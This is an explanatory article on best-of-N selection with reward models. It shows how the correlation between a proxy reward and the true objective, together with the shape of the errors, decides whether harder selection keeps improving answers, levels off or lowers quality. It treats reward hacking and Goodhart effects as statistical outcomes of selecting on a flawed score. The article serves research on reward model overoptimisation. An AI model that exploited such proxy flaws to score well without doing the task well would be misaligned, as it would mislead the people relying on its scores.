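# How the correlation between a proxy reward and the true objective governs overfitting under selection

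## What does it mean to select against a proxy, and to overfit it?

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get better answers from a language model without further training. An operator sends the model a prompt, draws N candidate answers, scores each one automatically and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The automatic score is a proxy. The operator wants an answer that is helpful, accurate or correct, but checking this usually requires a person to read it carefully. The true reward of an output is its score on that intended objective, and the proxy reward is the score used for selection. The two agree only partly. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure loses its value once people make it their target, and best-of-N makes the proxy a target by selecting the output with the highest proxy reward. As N grows, the true reward of the selected answers usually rises at first,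 then may level off or fall.

The correlation between the two rewards may not be enough to determine when this happens, because it describes all the candidates, while the result of selection depends only on the few with the highest scores. A proxy that agrees closely with the true reward overall may therefore not withstand more selection than one that agrees loosely.

### A reward model and five candidates

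The proxy is usually a reward model, a language model that developers have trained to predict human judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid labellers to read a post from the website Reddit together with two summaries of it and to pick the better summary. They then trained a model to output a single number r for a post x and a summary y, by minimising the average over all comparisons of

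−log σ( r(x, better summary) − r(x, worse summary) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the score of the preferred summary rises above the score of the other. Only the difference enters, so adding the same constant to every score for a post changes nothing. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparing them with true rewards calls for standardised units: distances from the average, counted in standard deviations.

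Some of the errors such a model makes follow a pattern. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, although the posters were not asking for advice. Their smaller reward model scored the spoiled summary higher than the original in about two thirds of cases, and the larger one did so in about a quarter.

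Best-of-N uses a reward model to choose one output from several. The operator samples N candidates independently from the reference policy, which is the language model before any selection. The reward model scores each candidate, and the operator returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that N is five and the task is to summarise a post. The table uses invented scores on a common scale from 0 to 10.

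| Candidate summary | True reward | Proxy reward | Error (proxy − true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misses the main point | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B: correct but vague | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| C: complete and accurate | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| D: mostly accurate, ends with a stray request for advice | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| E: clumsy, with one mistake | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Best-of-5 returns D, although C is the best summary. The five errors add up to zero, so the reward model's scores on this set are neither too high nor too low on average. The selected summary still has an error of +3, because a large positive error can raise a summary's score enough for it to be selected.

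### N as an amount of selection

An output's quantile u is the share of the reference policy's possible outputs that have a lower proxy reward. For a single random candidate, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of N candidates falls below a given u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so its probability density at u is N·u^(N−1). As N grows, this density concentrates near u = 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that at N = 64 about half of the selection weight is above the 99th percentile of the proxy score. More precisely, the share is 47%, compared with 4% at N = 4 (own arithmetic).

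A standard way to put a number on this shift is the KL divergence from the reference policy. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made them. For best-of-N that factor is the density just given. Its logarithm is log N + (N−1)·log u, and the average of log u for the winner is −1/N, which leaves

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The formula gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.86 for N = 128 (own arithmetic). OpenAI explains the formula intuitively in a post on measuring Goodhart's law. Taking the best of N is roughly like keeping only the top 1/N of the distribution, which would give log N, and the exact answer is slightly lower. Because the growth is logarithmic, best-of-N needs many samples to apply even mild selection, and reaching 10 nats takes an N of about 60,000.

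Many papers have treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the true KL divergence when the N samples are unlikely to contain repeats, as with long free-form answers, but inaccurate when there are few possible outputs. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

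KL divergence also doesn't compare well across methods. Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the proxy reward. At the same average proxy reward, human judges found the outputs of reinforcement learning and best-of-N similar in quality, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model in KL. Within best-of-N, either N or its KL value can be used to measure how strong the selection is.

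### What a correlation of 0.3 or 0.7 looks like

The Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between the two rewards is to linear. It is the average, over all candidates, of the product of the two standardised rewards. It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relation and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both rewards put the candidates in the same order, even if the relation isn't linear. We write ρ for either correlation and specify which one where it matters.

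For the five summaries in the table, the Pearson correlation is 0.73 and the Spearman correlation is 0.80 (own arithmetic). If D's proxy reward is raised from 9 to 90, the winner and the Spearman correlation stay the same, but the Pearson correlation drops to 0.29. Best-of-N uses only the order of the proxy scores, which is a reason to use ranks for the proxy. For the true objective, the sizes of the differences matter too, because picking a slightly worse answer does less harm than picking a terrible one, and the Spearman correlation discards that information.

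*Raiders of the Lost Correlation*, a guide to correlation in the medical sciences, calls correlations above 0.7 very strong, those between 0.3 and 0.5 fair, and those below 0.3 poor. If the proxy and true rewards jointly follow a normal distribution, the proxy puts two randomly drawn candidates in the right order 60% of the time at ρ = 0.3 and 75% at ρ = 0.7, compared with 50% by chance (own arithmetic). On a scatter plot, the upward tilt is barely visible at 0.3 and plain at 0.7, but even at 0.7, candidates with high proxy scores vary widely in true reward.

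Published correlations for reward models can be close to the lower of these two values. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) compared three open reward models with a stronger one on a set of general instructions and found average Spearman correlations of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.40. They chose the three models to test, under varied conditions, their method of adding a term to the proxy reward that favours typical outputs. These models are older and fairly weak, so the figures do not describe today's best reward models.

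### Shortfall, plateau and downturn

Researchers use "overfitting", "overoptimisation" and "reward hacking" for outcomes that differ widely in how much harm they do. The five summaries in the table illustrate this. For each N from 1 to 5, we can apply best-of-N to every possible set of N summaries and average the results. OpenAI describes this averaging as an efficient way to estimate results for many values of N from one pool of samples. As N rises, the winner's average proxy reward climbs from 5 to 6.8, 7.9, 8.6 and 9, while its average true reward goes from 5 to 6, 6.5, 6.4 and 6 (own arithmetic).

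The shortfall is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward, in standardised units. Here it grows from 0.2 at N = 2 to 1.0 at N = 5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the word in much the same sense, for the gap between predicted and actual reward. A shortfall alone is no reason to select less, because up to N = 3 every extra candidate still improves the summary, though by less than the proxy reward rises. It misleads only people who read the proxy score as a forecast of quality.

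A plateau is a range of N in which more selection no longer raises the true reward. The extra candidates use computing time but make the answers neither better nor worse. In a downturn, more selection lowers the true reward. In the example, the average true reward falls by half a point from N = 3 to N = 5, so an operator who had stopped at N = 3 would have had better summaries. The Pearson correlation in this example is 0.73. A pool of five is not evidence about real reward models, but it shows that a downturn can occur even when the correlation is high.

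In real data, a plateau and a downturn are easy to confuse because even a flat curve has a highest point if it is noisy. Gui and colleagues therefore count a downturn only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the largest N lies entirely above zero. The interval accounts for having picked the peak after seeing the data. Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), list two other shapes that are possible in principle. The true reward can fall from the first step of selection, or it can fall at first and later recover.

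Researchers disagree about how common downturns are. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that light reinforcement learning against an early version of their reward model improved summaries, as judged by humans, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in 2022, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still calls the pattern characteristic of standard best-of-N. But Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model and found such failures rare, all in code generation. Their pools held 32 answers per prompt, however, and they note that no pool can rule out a downturn at an N larger than its size.

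"Overfitting" is a fair word for this, even though best-of-N trains nothing. In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the random quirks of its training sample along with the real pattern. Its score on the sample is a proxy for its performance on new data, so Gao and colleagues describe ordinary overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. In best-of-N, the reward model's error plays the role of those quirks. Each proxy reward is a true reward plus an error, and a candidate can rank first because either one is high. With more candidates, at least one large error becomes more likely. The same effect in auctions is called the winner's curse, because the winning bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the prize the most.

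### Gold reward models in place of people

Drawing these curves requires measuring the true reward of many outputs, and human labels are expensive. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues alone took thousands of labeller hours, and detecting small differences between one N and the next takes even more labels. To avoid this cost, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for the true reward. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then tracked both the proxy and gold scores as selection against the proxy grew stronger. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, a correctness check can replace the gold model, as in the work of Gui and colleagues. These checks make few mistakes, but they are available only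 for some tasks and measure only correctness.

The substitution leaves out any difference between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Labellers sometimes choose an output that only appears to do what they intended, and an experiment that uses a model of labels as its ground truth cannot detect this. People also disagree about which output is better. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

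A second problem directly affects ρ. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so a proxy and a gold model may make the same errors. Shared errors count as agreement, so the experiment shows a higher correlation and a smaller shortfall than people would have found. Even without shared errors, a proxy's correlation with a gold model does not determine its correlation with the true reward. If a proxy correlates at 0.4 with a gold model that itself correlates at 0.8 with the true reward, the proxy's correlation with the true reward could be anywhere between −0.23 and 0.87 (own arithmetic).

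## What does a given correlation buy when scores are normally distributed?

The effect of ρ is easiest to calculate when the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal. Each reward then follows a bell curve, and the average true reward of candidates with a given proxy score rises linearly with that score. Real reward models may not behave this way, but the normal case gives a baseline for comparing measured gains.

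### The true gain is ρ times m(N)

Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

T = ρ·P + √(1 − ρ²)·E,

where E is a standard normal variable independent of P. It stands for everything about the true reward that the proxy misses.

Best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest P. Let m(N) be the average of the highest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so that the winner's proxy reward averages m(N). The winner's E averages zero, because the choice depends only on P and E is independent of P. The average gain in true reward over a random candidate is therefore

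ρ·m(N),

in standard deviations of true reward. The table shows the result for three correlations (own arithmetic).

| N | Proxy gain, m(N) | True gain, ρ = 0.3 | True gain, ρ = 0.4 | True gain, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.64 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 1.82 |

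Selecting with a perfect proxy would gain m(N). *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that, in a model with normal rewards, no selection rule can gain more than this on average from N candidates. The correlation is therefore the fraction of the attainable gain that the proxy delivers, and when scores are normal this fraction is the same at every N.

At ρ = 0.3 and N = 128, the selected answer's proxy reward averages 2.59, which is higher than that of 99.5% of the reference policy's answers. Its true reward averages 0.78, which is higher than that of about 78% of them. True rewards vary widely around that average, so about one selected answer in five is still worse than the average unselected one (own arithmetic).

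The gains also shrink quickly as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives √(2 log N) as an upper bound on m(N), and m(N) approaches this bound as N becomes very large. At ρ = 0.3, going from one candidate to two adds 0.17 to the true reward, while going from 64 to 128 adds less than half as much. When the true reward is plotted against N on a linear axis, the curve can seem to level off even though it never stops rising.

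### A better proxy or more candidates

Because the gain is a product, an operator can get the same improvement by raising either ρ or N. A proxy with ρ = 0.3 reaches a gain of 0.78 at N = 128, while a proxy with ρ = 0.66 reaches the same gain with about five candidates.

Smaller improvements in the proxy can also replace many candidates. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the gain by a third. Getting the same increase from more candidates requires m(N) to rise by a third, which takes a larger multiple of N as N grows. Starting from N = 16, it takes about 66 candidates, or four times as many. Starting from 64, it takes about 670, and starting from 1,000, about 75,000. At N = 16, doubling ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 gives the same gain as keeping ρ at 0.3 and increasing N to about 2,900 (own arithmetic).

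Drug researchers face a similar choice between better tests and more compounds. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became far more efficient. In their model, each compound has a score on a laboratory test and a later clinical outcome. The two are jointly normal, and their correlation is the test's predictive validity. Only compounds that score above a threshold go forward, and success is the share of these that work.

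Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved this share more than screening ten times as many compounds did. When the correlation was very low, screening more compounds barely helped. Repeating the analysis with other distributions often gave similar results, but sometimes different ones. Their figures don't convert directly into ρ·m(N), because Scannell and Bosley counted successes above a high threshold instead of averaging the gain. In both calculations, however, extra candidates help more when the proxy is better.

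Scannell and Bosley also found that adding a second test can make decisions worse if it correlates strongly with the first test but weakly with the clinical outcome. The same could happen when an operator combines several reward models.

More speculatively, they suggest that the industry declined because the most predictive disease models led to effective treatments, after which researchers moved on to diseases with worse models. A follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, again treats the correlation with clinical benefit as the quantity to improve.

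Personnel psychologists use the same product to value hiring tests, and call the correlation between test scores and later job performance the test's validity. If an employer hires the top scorer of ten applicants using a test with a validity of 0.3, the hire's expected performance is 0.46 standard deviations above the average applicant's (own arithmetic). The employer can multiply this by the monetary value of one standard deviation of performance to get the test's benefit, then compare that with its cost. Even a weak test can pay for itself if testing is cheap and performance varies a lot. Similarly, a weak reward model can be worth using when generating candidates takes little compute.

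### The shortfall and the optimizer's curse

With a proxy gain of m(N) and a true gain of ρ·m(N), the shortfall is

(1 − ρ)·m(N).

When the candidate with the highest proxy score is selected from N, the expected gap between its proxy score and its true reward grows with N. At ρ = 0.3, the gap grows from 0.39 standard deviations at N = 2 to 1.82 at N = 128 (own arithmetic), and it has no upper limit. The expected true reward still rises with each additional candidate if ρ is positive, stays flat if ρ is zero, and falls if ρ is negative.

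Decision analysts call this gap the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They considered a decision-maker who ranks options by uncertain estimates of their value and takes the highest estimate at face value. In their simplest example, quoted on the EA Forum, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. This number is m(3), and all of it is shortfall because the options have the same true value.

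Smith and Winkler also varied the distance between the options' true values. They corrected their published figures for this case in 2007. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, instead of the 0.22 in the original paper, but the decision-maker still picks the best option 73% of the time. With true values three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07, and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

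The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he argues that the decision may be good, but it is a mistake to expect the result to be as good as the estimate.

The winner's curse in auctions has a similar mathematical structure, as Gelman agrees in a reply to a reader. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell. If the prize is worth the same to every bidder, bids differ only because of errors or strategy, so selecting the most optimistic estimate finds no extra value, which corresponds to ρ = 0. Answers from a language model differ in true reward, so selecting by a positively correlated proxy favors some real quality along with the error.

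In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule. The analyst combines a prior distribution for the true values with the noisy estimates, which pulls high estimates down. In the normal model with standardised rewards, this means multiplying every proxy reward by ρ. The forecast is then right on average, but the order of the candidates, and so the winner, stays the same.

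Another way to avoid an inflated forecast is to evaluate the winner separately. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares methods for estimating the value of the best treatment after an experiment. Cross-fitting, which selects the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, performs best when the treatments are similar. An operator could apply the same idea by having people rate a sample of the selected answers.

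### The same result in raw units

The formula can look different when the rewards are in raw units. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both parts are normal. For a candidate with proxy reward s, the expected true reward is then

average true reward + (s − average proxy reward) · Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise)).

The fraction at the end is the regression slope, which is how much the expected true reward rises for each extra point of proxy reward. It equals ρ². Since the noise is independent, the covariance of the two rewards is Var(truth). Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives ρ = SD(truth)/SD(proxy), and squaring this gives the slope.

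A slope of ρ² may seem to contradict a gain of ρ·m(N), but the two describe the same result on different scales. Suppose that true rewards have a standard deviation of 3 points and proxy rewards one of 10 points, so that ρ = 0.3 and the slope is 0.09. At N = 128, the winner's proxy reward is on average 25.9 points above the mean. Multiplying by 0.09 gives an expected true gain of 2.3 points, or 0.78 standard deviations of true reward, as in the table (own arithmetic). In general,

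ρ² · m(N) · SD(proxy) = ρ · m(N) · SD(truth),

because ρ·SD(proxy) = SD(truth). In raw points, only 9% of the reported gain is real, while in standardised units the figure is 30%. The slope equals ρ² only when the proxy has the same units as the true reward and its errors are independent of that reward.

Animal and plant breeders have long used both versions. In lecture notes on quantitative genetics, Walsh (2016), *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, gives the breeder's equation as

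R = h²S.

Here S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average on a trait, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variance that comes from additive genetic differences, which are the differences that predict the offspring's average. Walsh also writes the equation as R = i·h·σ, where i is S in standard deviations of the trait and σ is the standard deviation of the animals' genetic values. Here h corresponds to ρ because it is the correlation between the trait and the genetic value, and i corresponds to m(N).

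Breeders usually keep a fixed top fraction of the population instead of the best of a small group. Walsh calculates that keeping the top 5% gives i = 2.06. Taking the best of 20 gives m(20) = 1.87 (own arithmetic), which is slightly weaker because some groups of 20 contain no candidate from the top 5%.

Strictly, the breeder's equation holds for only one generation, because selection changes the population's genes and therefore its heritability. Best-of-N avoids this problem by drawing all its candidates from a fixed reference policy. Reinforcement learning is more like breeding over many generations, because each update changes the policy that produces the next outputs. A correlation measured at the start may therefore not hold later.

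Breeders can also improve the correlation itself by judging an animal by the average of its offspring instead of its own trait. Walsh shows that this becomes more accurate as the number of offspring grows. Averaging several proxy scores for each answer works similarly if their errors are independent. Four scores that each have ρ = 0.3 would give an average with ρ = 0.53. At N = 16, this would help as much as increasing N to about 700 (own arithmetic). However, reward models tend to share errors, and averaging doesn't remove an error they all make.

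### Why regression to the mean cannot cause a downturn

Gao and colleagues use the noise model to find out what could have caused the downturns in their experiments. They follow Manheim and Garrabrant in dividing the effects of Goodhart's law into four kinds. One of these, regressional Goodhart, is the loss that comes from selecting partly on noise. It is a case of regression to the mean, in which things chosen for an extreme measurement tend to be less extreme on what the measurement was meant to capture.

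When the true reward and the noise are normal and independent, the expected true reward rises with the proxy reward at a slope between 0 and 1, so more selection can't lower the average true reward. Gao and colleagues prove that the slope is nearly the same when the noise isn't normal but stays within a narrow range. Their gold reward did fall, so they conclude that either the noise didn't meet these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

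They suspect mainly extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches unusual outputs where the proxy is less closely related to the true objective. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers so long that extra length no longer helps. The noise model can't confirm this explanation, since it only rules out regression to the mean as the sole cause.

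The shape of their best-of-N curves shows the difference from the baseline. Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward with

d·(α − β·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants estimated from the data. In the normal model, m(N) is very close to 1.3·d for every N from 2 to 128, so the true gain is about 1.3·ρ·d, a nearly straight line through zero (own arithmetic). This matches the fitted formula with β = 0. Gao and colleagues accordingly attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart, and most of β to extremal Goodhart. The split is approximate, because their proxy scores didn't follow a straight line closely enough for a good fit.

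The baseline's main prediction doesn't require the true reward to be normal. Gui and colleagues prove that whenever the true reward is bounded and the errors are normal and independent of it, the average true reward never falls as N grows and eventually approaches the highest possible value. In their simulations with uniformly distributed true rewards, normal errors produced no downturn at any of six correlations for N up to 512. Errors with much heavier tails did produce downturns.

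Proxy scores can look normal without being jointly normal with the true reward. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats correct and incorrect answers as two groups, each with its own distribution of scores. Even if both distributions are normal, best-of-N can start to pick worse answers when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely, because incorrect answers can then take most of the highest scores despite scoring lower on average. The errors in this case depend on the true reward, so the two rewards aren't jointly normal and ρ·m(N) no longer gives the gain.

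## Why can harder selection lower the true reward when the correlation is positive?

When proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, the average true reward changes linearly with the proxy score, so harder selection raises the expected true reward whenever the correlation is positive. With other proxies, the average true reward can rise with the proxy score for most candidates but fall among the very highest scorers. These top scorers are too few to change the correlation much, but best-of-N picks them more often as N grows, so the expected true reward can fall.

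### The calibration curve

The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true reward of candidates at quantile u of the proxy score. Q(0.5) is the average for answers with a median score, and Q(0.99) is the average for answers that outscore 99% of the reference policy's outputs. Since the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1), the average true reward after selection is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

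Khalaf and colleagues used the same formula in 2025, and Gui and colleagues use it to find out when best-of-N can fail. The formula applies when no two candidates have the same proxy score. Across many prompts, Q is the average of the individual prompts' curves.

The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the errors doesn't matter in itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount and still picks the best one.

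A rank correlation also depends on the curve Q(u), but weights it differently. The covariance between the true reward and the proxy quantile is the integral of (u − ½)·Q(u), which gives the top 1% of candidates 2% of the total weight (own arithmetic). V(64) gives them 47% of the weight.

### A proxy that fails only in its top 1%

Suppose each answer is either right, with a true reward of 1, or wrong, with a true reward of 0. Under proxy A, the share of right answers rises steadily with the proxy score's percentile, from 10% at the bottom to 89% at the 99th percentile. In the top 1%, only 10% are right, perhaps because a few wrong answers contain something that the reward model badly overrates. The share of right answers at quantile u is therefore Q(u) = 0.1 + 0.8u up to u = 0.99 and Q(u) = 0.1 above it.

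The Spearman correlation between proxy A and the true reward is 0.43. It would be 0.46 without the defect. Proxy B has the same correlation of 0.43 but no defect, and its share of right answers rises in a straight line from 12% to 88%. For proxy A, the formula gives

V(N) = 0.1 + 0.8 · N/(N+1) · 0.99^(N+1).

The table compares the two proxies (own arithmetic).

| N | Weight on the top 1% of scores | Right answers, proxy A | Right answers, proxy B |
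|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 71% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 75% | 81% |
| 16 | 15% | 73% | 83% |
| 64 | 47% | 51% | 86% |
| 256 | 92% | 16% | 87% |

Proxy A does best with nine or ten candidates. From N = 69 onward, it does worse than choosing an answer at random, and its accuracy approaches 10% as N grows further. Someone who measured only the correlation couldn't tell the two proxies apart, and in a test with four candidates their accuracies would differ by two percentage points.

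Gui and colleagues prove a limit on the effect of such a defect. If two calibration curves differ only in the top share δ of scores, their values of V(N) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of the true reward. This bound never exceeds N·δ times that range. With four candidates, a defect in the top 1% can change the accuracy by at most four points. A defect in the top 0.01% can't change it by more than four points for any N up to 400, so a rising curve measured on a pool of answers can't rule out a downturn at a larger N.

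### No downturn without a bend in the curve

An extra candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner. For any quantile u, the current winner of N is below u with probability u^N, and the newcomer is above u with probability 1 − u. The gain from adding one candidate is therefore the sum of all the small rises and falls in Q, each weighted by the chance of jumping across it:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

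The weight is never negative, so if Q never falls, neither does V. The weight is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of adding a 101st candidate depends mostly on the slope of the curve around the 99th percentile. Under proxy A, going from nine candidates to ten gains 0.7 percentage points from the rising part of the curve and loses exactly as much from the drop at the 99th percentile (own arithmetic).

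Gui and colleagues extend this into a theorem about the whole shape of V(N), showing that it never has more turning points than the calibration curve Q. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, V either does the same or falls from N = 1 onwards, and the first N at which another candidate doesn't help is the best N overall. The theorem requires continuous scores and a curve that doesn't oscillate endlessly, but no assumption about the proxy's errors.

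The averaged curve can have several peaks even when each prompt's curve has only one, for example if easy prompts peak early and hard prompts peak late. The first N at which the averaged curve stops rising may then not be the best one.

### Three kinds of error with the same correlation

What makes the curve bend? Gui and colleagues answer this for proxies that equal the true reward plus an error. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

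- The error is independent of the true reward.
- The true reward has a maximum, and some candidates come arbitrarily close to it.
- The error has a smooth density that is positive everywhere.
- In the upper tail, the rate at which the logarithm of this density falls approaches a limit, which may be zero or infinite.

The result depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. Suppose right answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong answers have a true reward of 0. An answer with a proxy score of 5 is then either right with an error of 4 or wrong with an error of 5. If an error of 4 is far more likely than an error of 5, the answer is probably right. If the two errors are almost equally likely, the score is almost no help in telling whether the answer is right.

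The table shows the share of right answers at several scores when half of all candidates are right. Depending on the column, the errors follow a normal distribution, a Laplace distribution, or a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The Laplace density falls by a constant factor per unit of error, while the Student t density falls like a power of the error. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.45 in every column (own arithmetic).

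| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| Limit for very high scores | 100% | 80% | 50% |

With normal error, each further unit of error is less likely than the one before, so once a score is extreme enough, only the highest true reward can plausibly explain it. V(N) therefore keeps rising towards the maximum, although very slowly.

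With Laplace error, each extra unit of error reduces the probability density by the same factor. Above a certain score, a higher score therefore gives no further evidence of a higher true reward, and V(N) levels off between the average and maximum true reward. If b is the scale of the Laplace distribution, the plateau is the average true reward when each level r is weighted by its probability times e^(r/b).

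When the error is heavy-tailed, as with Student t, Pareto or log-normal distributions, a very large error is almost as likely to be slightly larger as slightly smaller. As N grows, V(N) then returns to the average of the unselected candidates. If any N beats a random choice, there is a best finite N, and selecting harder than that eventually loses the gain. Under these assumptions, very hard selection ends up about as good as a random choice, not worse.

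Whether independent errors can make Q fall depends on whether their distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace distributions are log-concave. Gui and colleagues prove that log-concave errors never make Q fall, however the true rewards are distributed. They also show that for every error distribution that isn't log-concave, there is a two-valued true reward for which Q falls over some range.

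Even if only a few answers have heavy-tailed errors, V(N) still returns to the average as N grows. For example, if the error is normal for 99.9% of answers and heavy-tailed for the other 0.1%, that 0.1% eventually gets nearly all the highest scores. Making these answers rarer only raises the N at which this happens.

### Errors that are largest for bad answers

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it selection can lower the true reward even when errors are normal. Gui and colleagues consider normal errors whose mean is zero at every level of true reward but whose spread varies continuously with that level. If the spread is largest at a single level, V(N) approaches that level as N grows. If that level is below the average true reward, enough selection does worse than choosing at random. If it is the lowest level, best-of-N ends up choosing the worst answers.

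The log probability that an answer gets an extreme score s contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread of the errors. The true reward enters only through a term proportional to s. If σ is the same for every answer, so is the squared term, and answers with higher true reward are more likely to get extreme scores. But if σ differs between groups of answers, the squared term outweighs the true reward, and the group with the largest σ gets the top scores even if its true reward is lower.

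Suppose that half of all candidates are right, and that proxy scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. The correlation between score and correctness is then 0.37. Among candidates with the same score, the share of right answers rises to 69% at about the 84th percentile, then falls back to 50% at the 99.2nd. At a score of 5 it is only 12% (own arithmetic). The curve resembles that of proxy A, although nothing here is heavy-tailed or biased. In a simulation by Gui and colleagues, a proxy of this type ranked 83% of pairs correctly and still produced a downturn in the true reward.

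They also give a version for right-or-wrong answers that needs no model of the error. At each score, the odds that an answer is right equal the overall odds times the ratio of that score's density among right answers to its density among wrong ones. The limit of best-of-N depends only on what happens to this ratio at the highest scores.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

Earlier papers derived several of these results differently, by examining whether the proxy remains informative among the selected candidates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the top share α of candidates and calculate the correlation between proxy and true reward within this group as α shrinks. They call the result weak Goodhart if the correlation approaches zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative, which makes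 further selection harmful. Their main results assume independent errors.

When both the true reward and the error are normal, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward among selected answers falls to zero extremely slowly as selection gets harder, and the true reward keeps rising. If the error is exponential and the true reward is bounded, this correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold, and the true reward levels off. If the error follows a power law and the true reward is bounded, the correlation becomes negative, and the true reward falls back to its average before selection. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, in proportion to the threshold. Bad answers need larger errors to be selected, so the ones that are selected tend to have higher proxy rewards than the good answers.

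El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show why it matters that the true reward is bounded. If both quantities follow power laws and the true reward has the heavier tail, the correlation among the survivors approaches 1. An extreme proxy score then usually comes from an exceptionally good candidate.

They use the heavy-tailed case to warn about how selective one can be at a given correlation. At ρ = 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and at ρ = 0.99 the limit is 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. These limits are rough and apply only to heavy-tailed errors. If they applied generally, they would rule out best-of-100 with practically any reward model. With independent normal errors, the same correlations allow any amount of selection.

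In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and define the terms by where the true reward ends up. Benign Goodhart means the correlation among the survivors vanishes but the true reward still goes to its maximum. Weak means the true reward stays below its maximum, and strong means it falls to its minimum. The same case can therefore have different names in the two papers.

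| Case | True reward under extreme selection | Name in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Name in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal true reward, independent normal error | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded true reward, independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded true reward, independent power-law error | Returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Heavy-tailed error, largest for bad answers | Falls to its minimum | Infinite, if there is no minimum | Strong |

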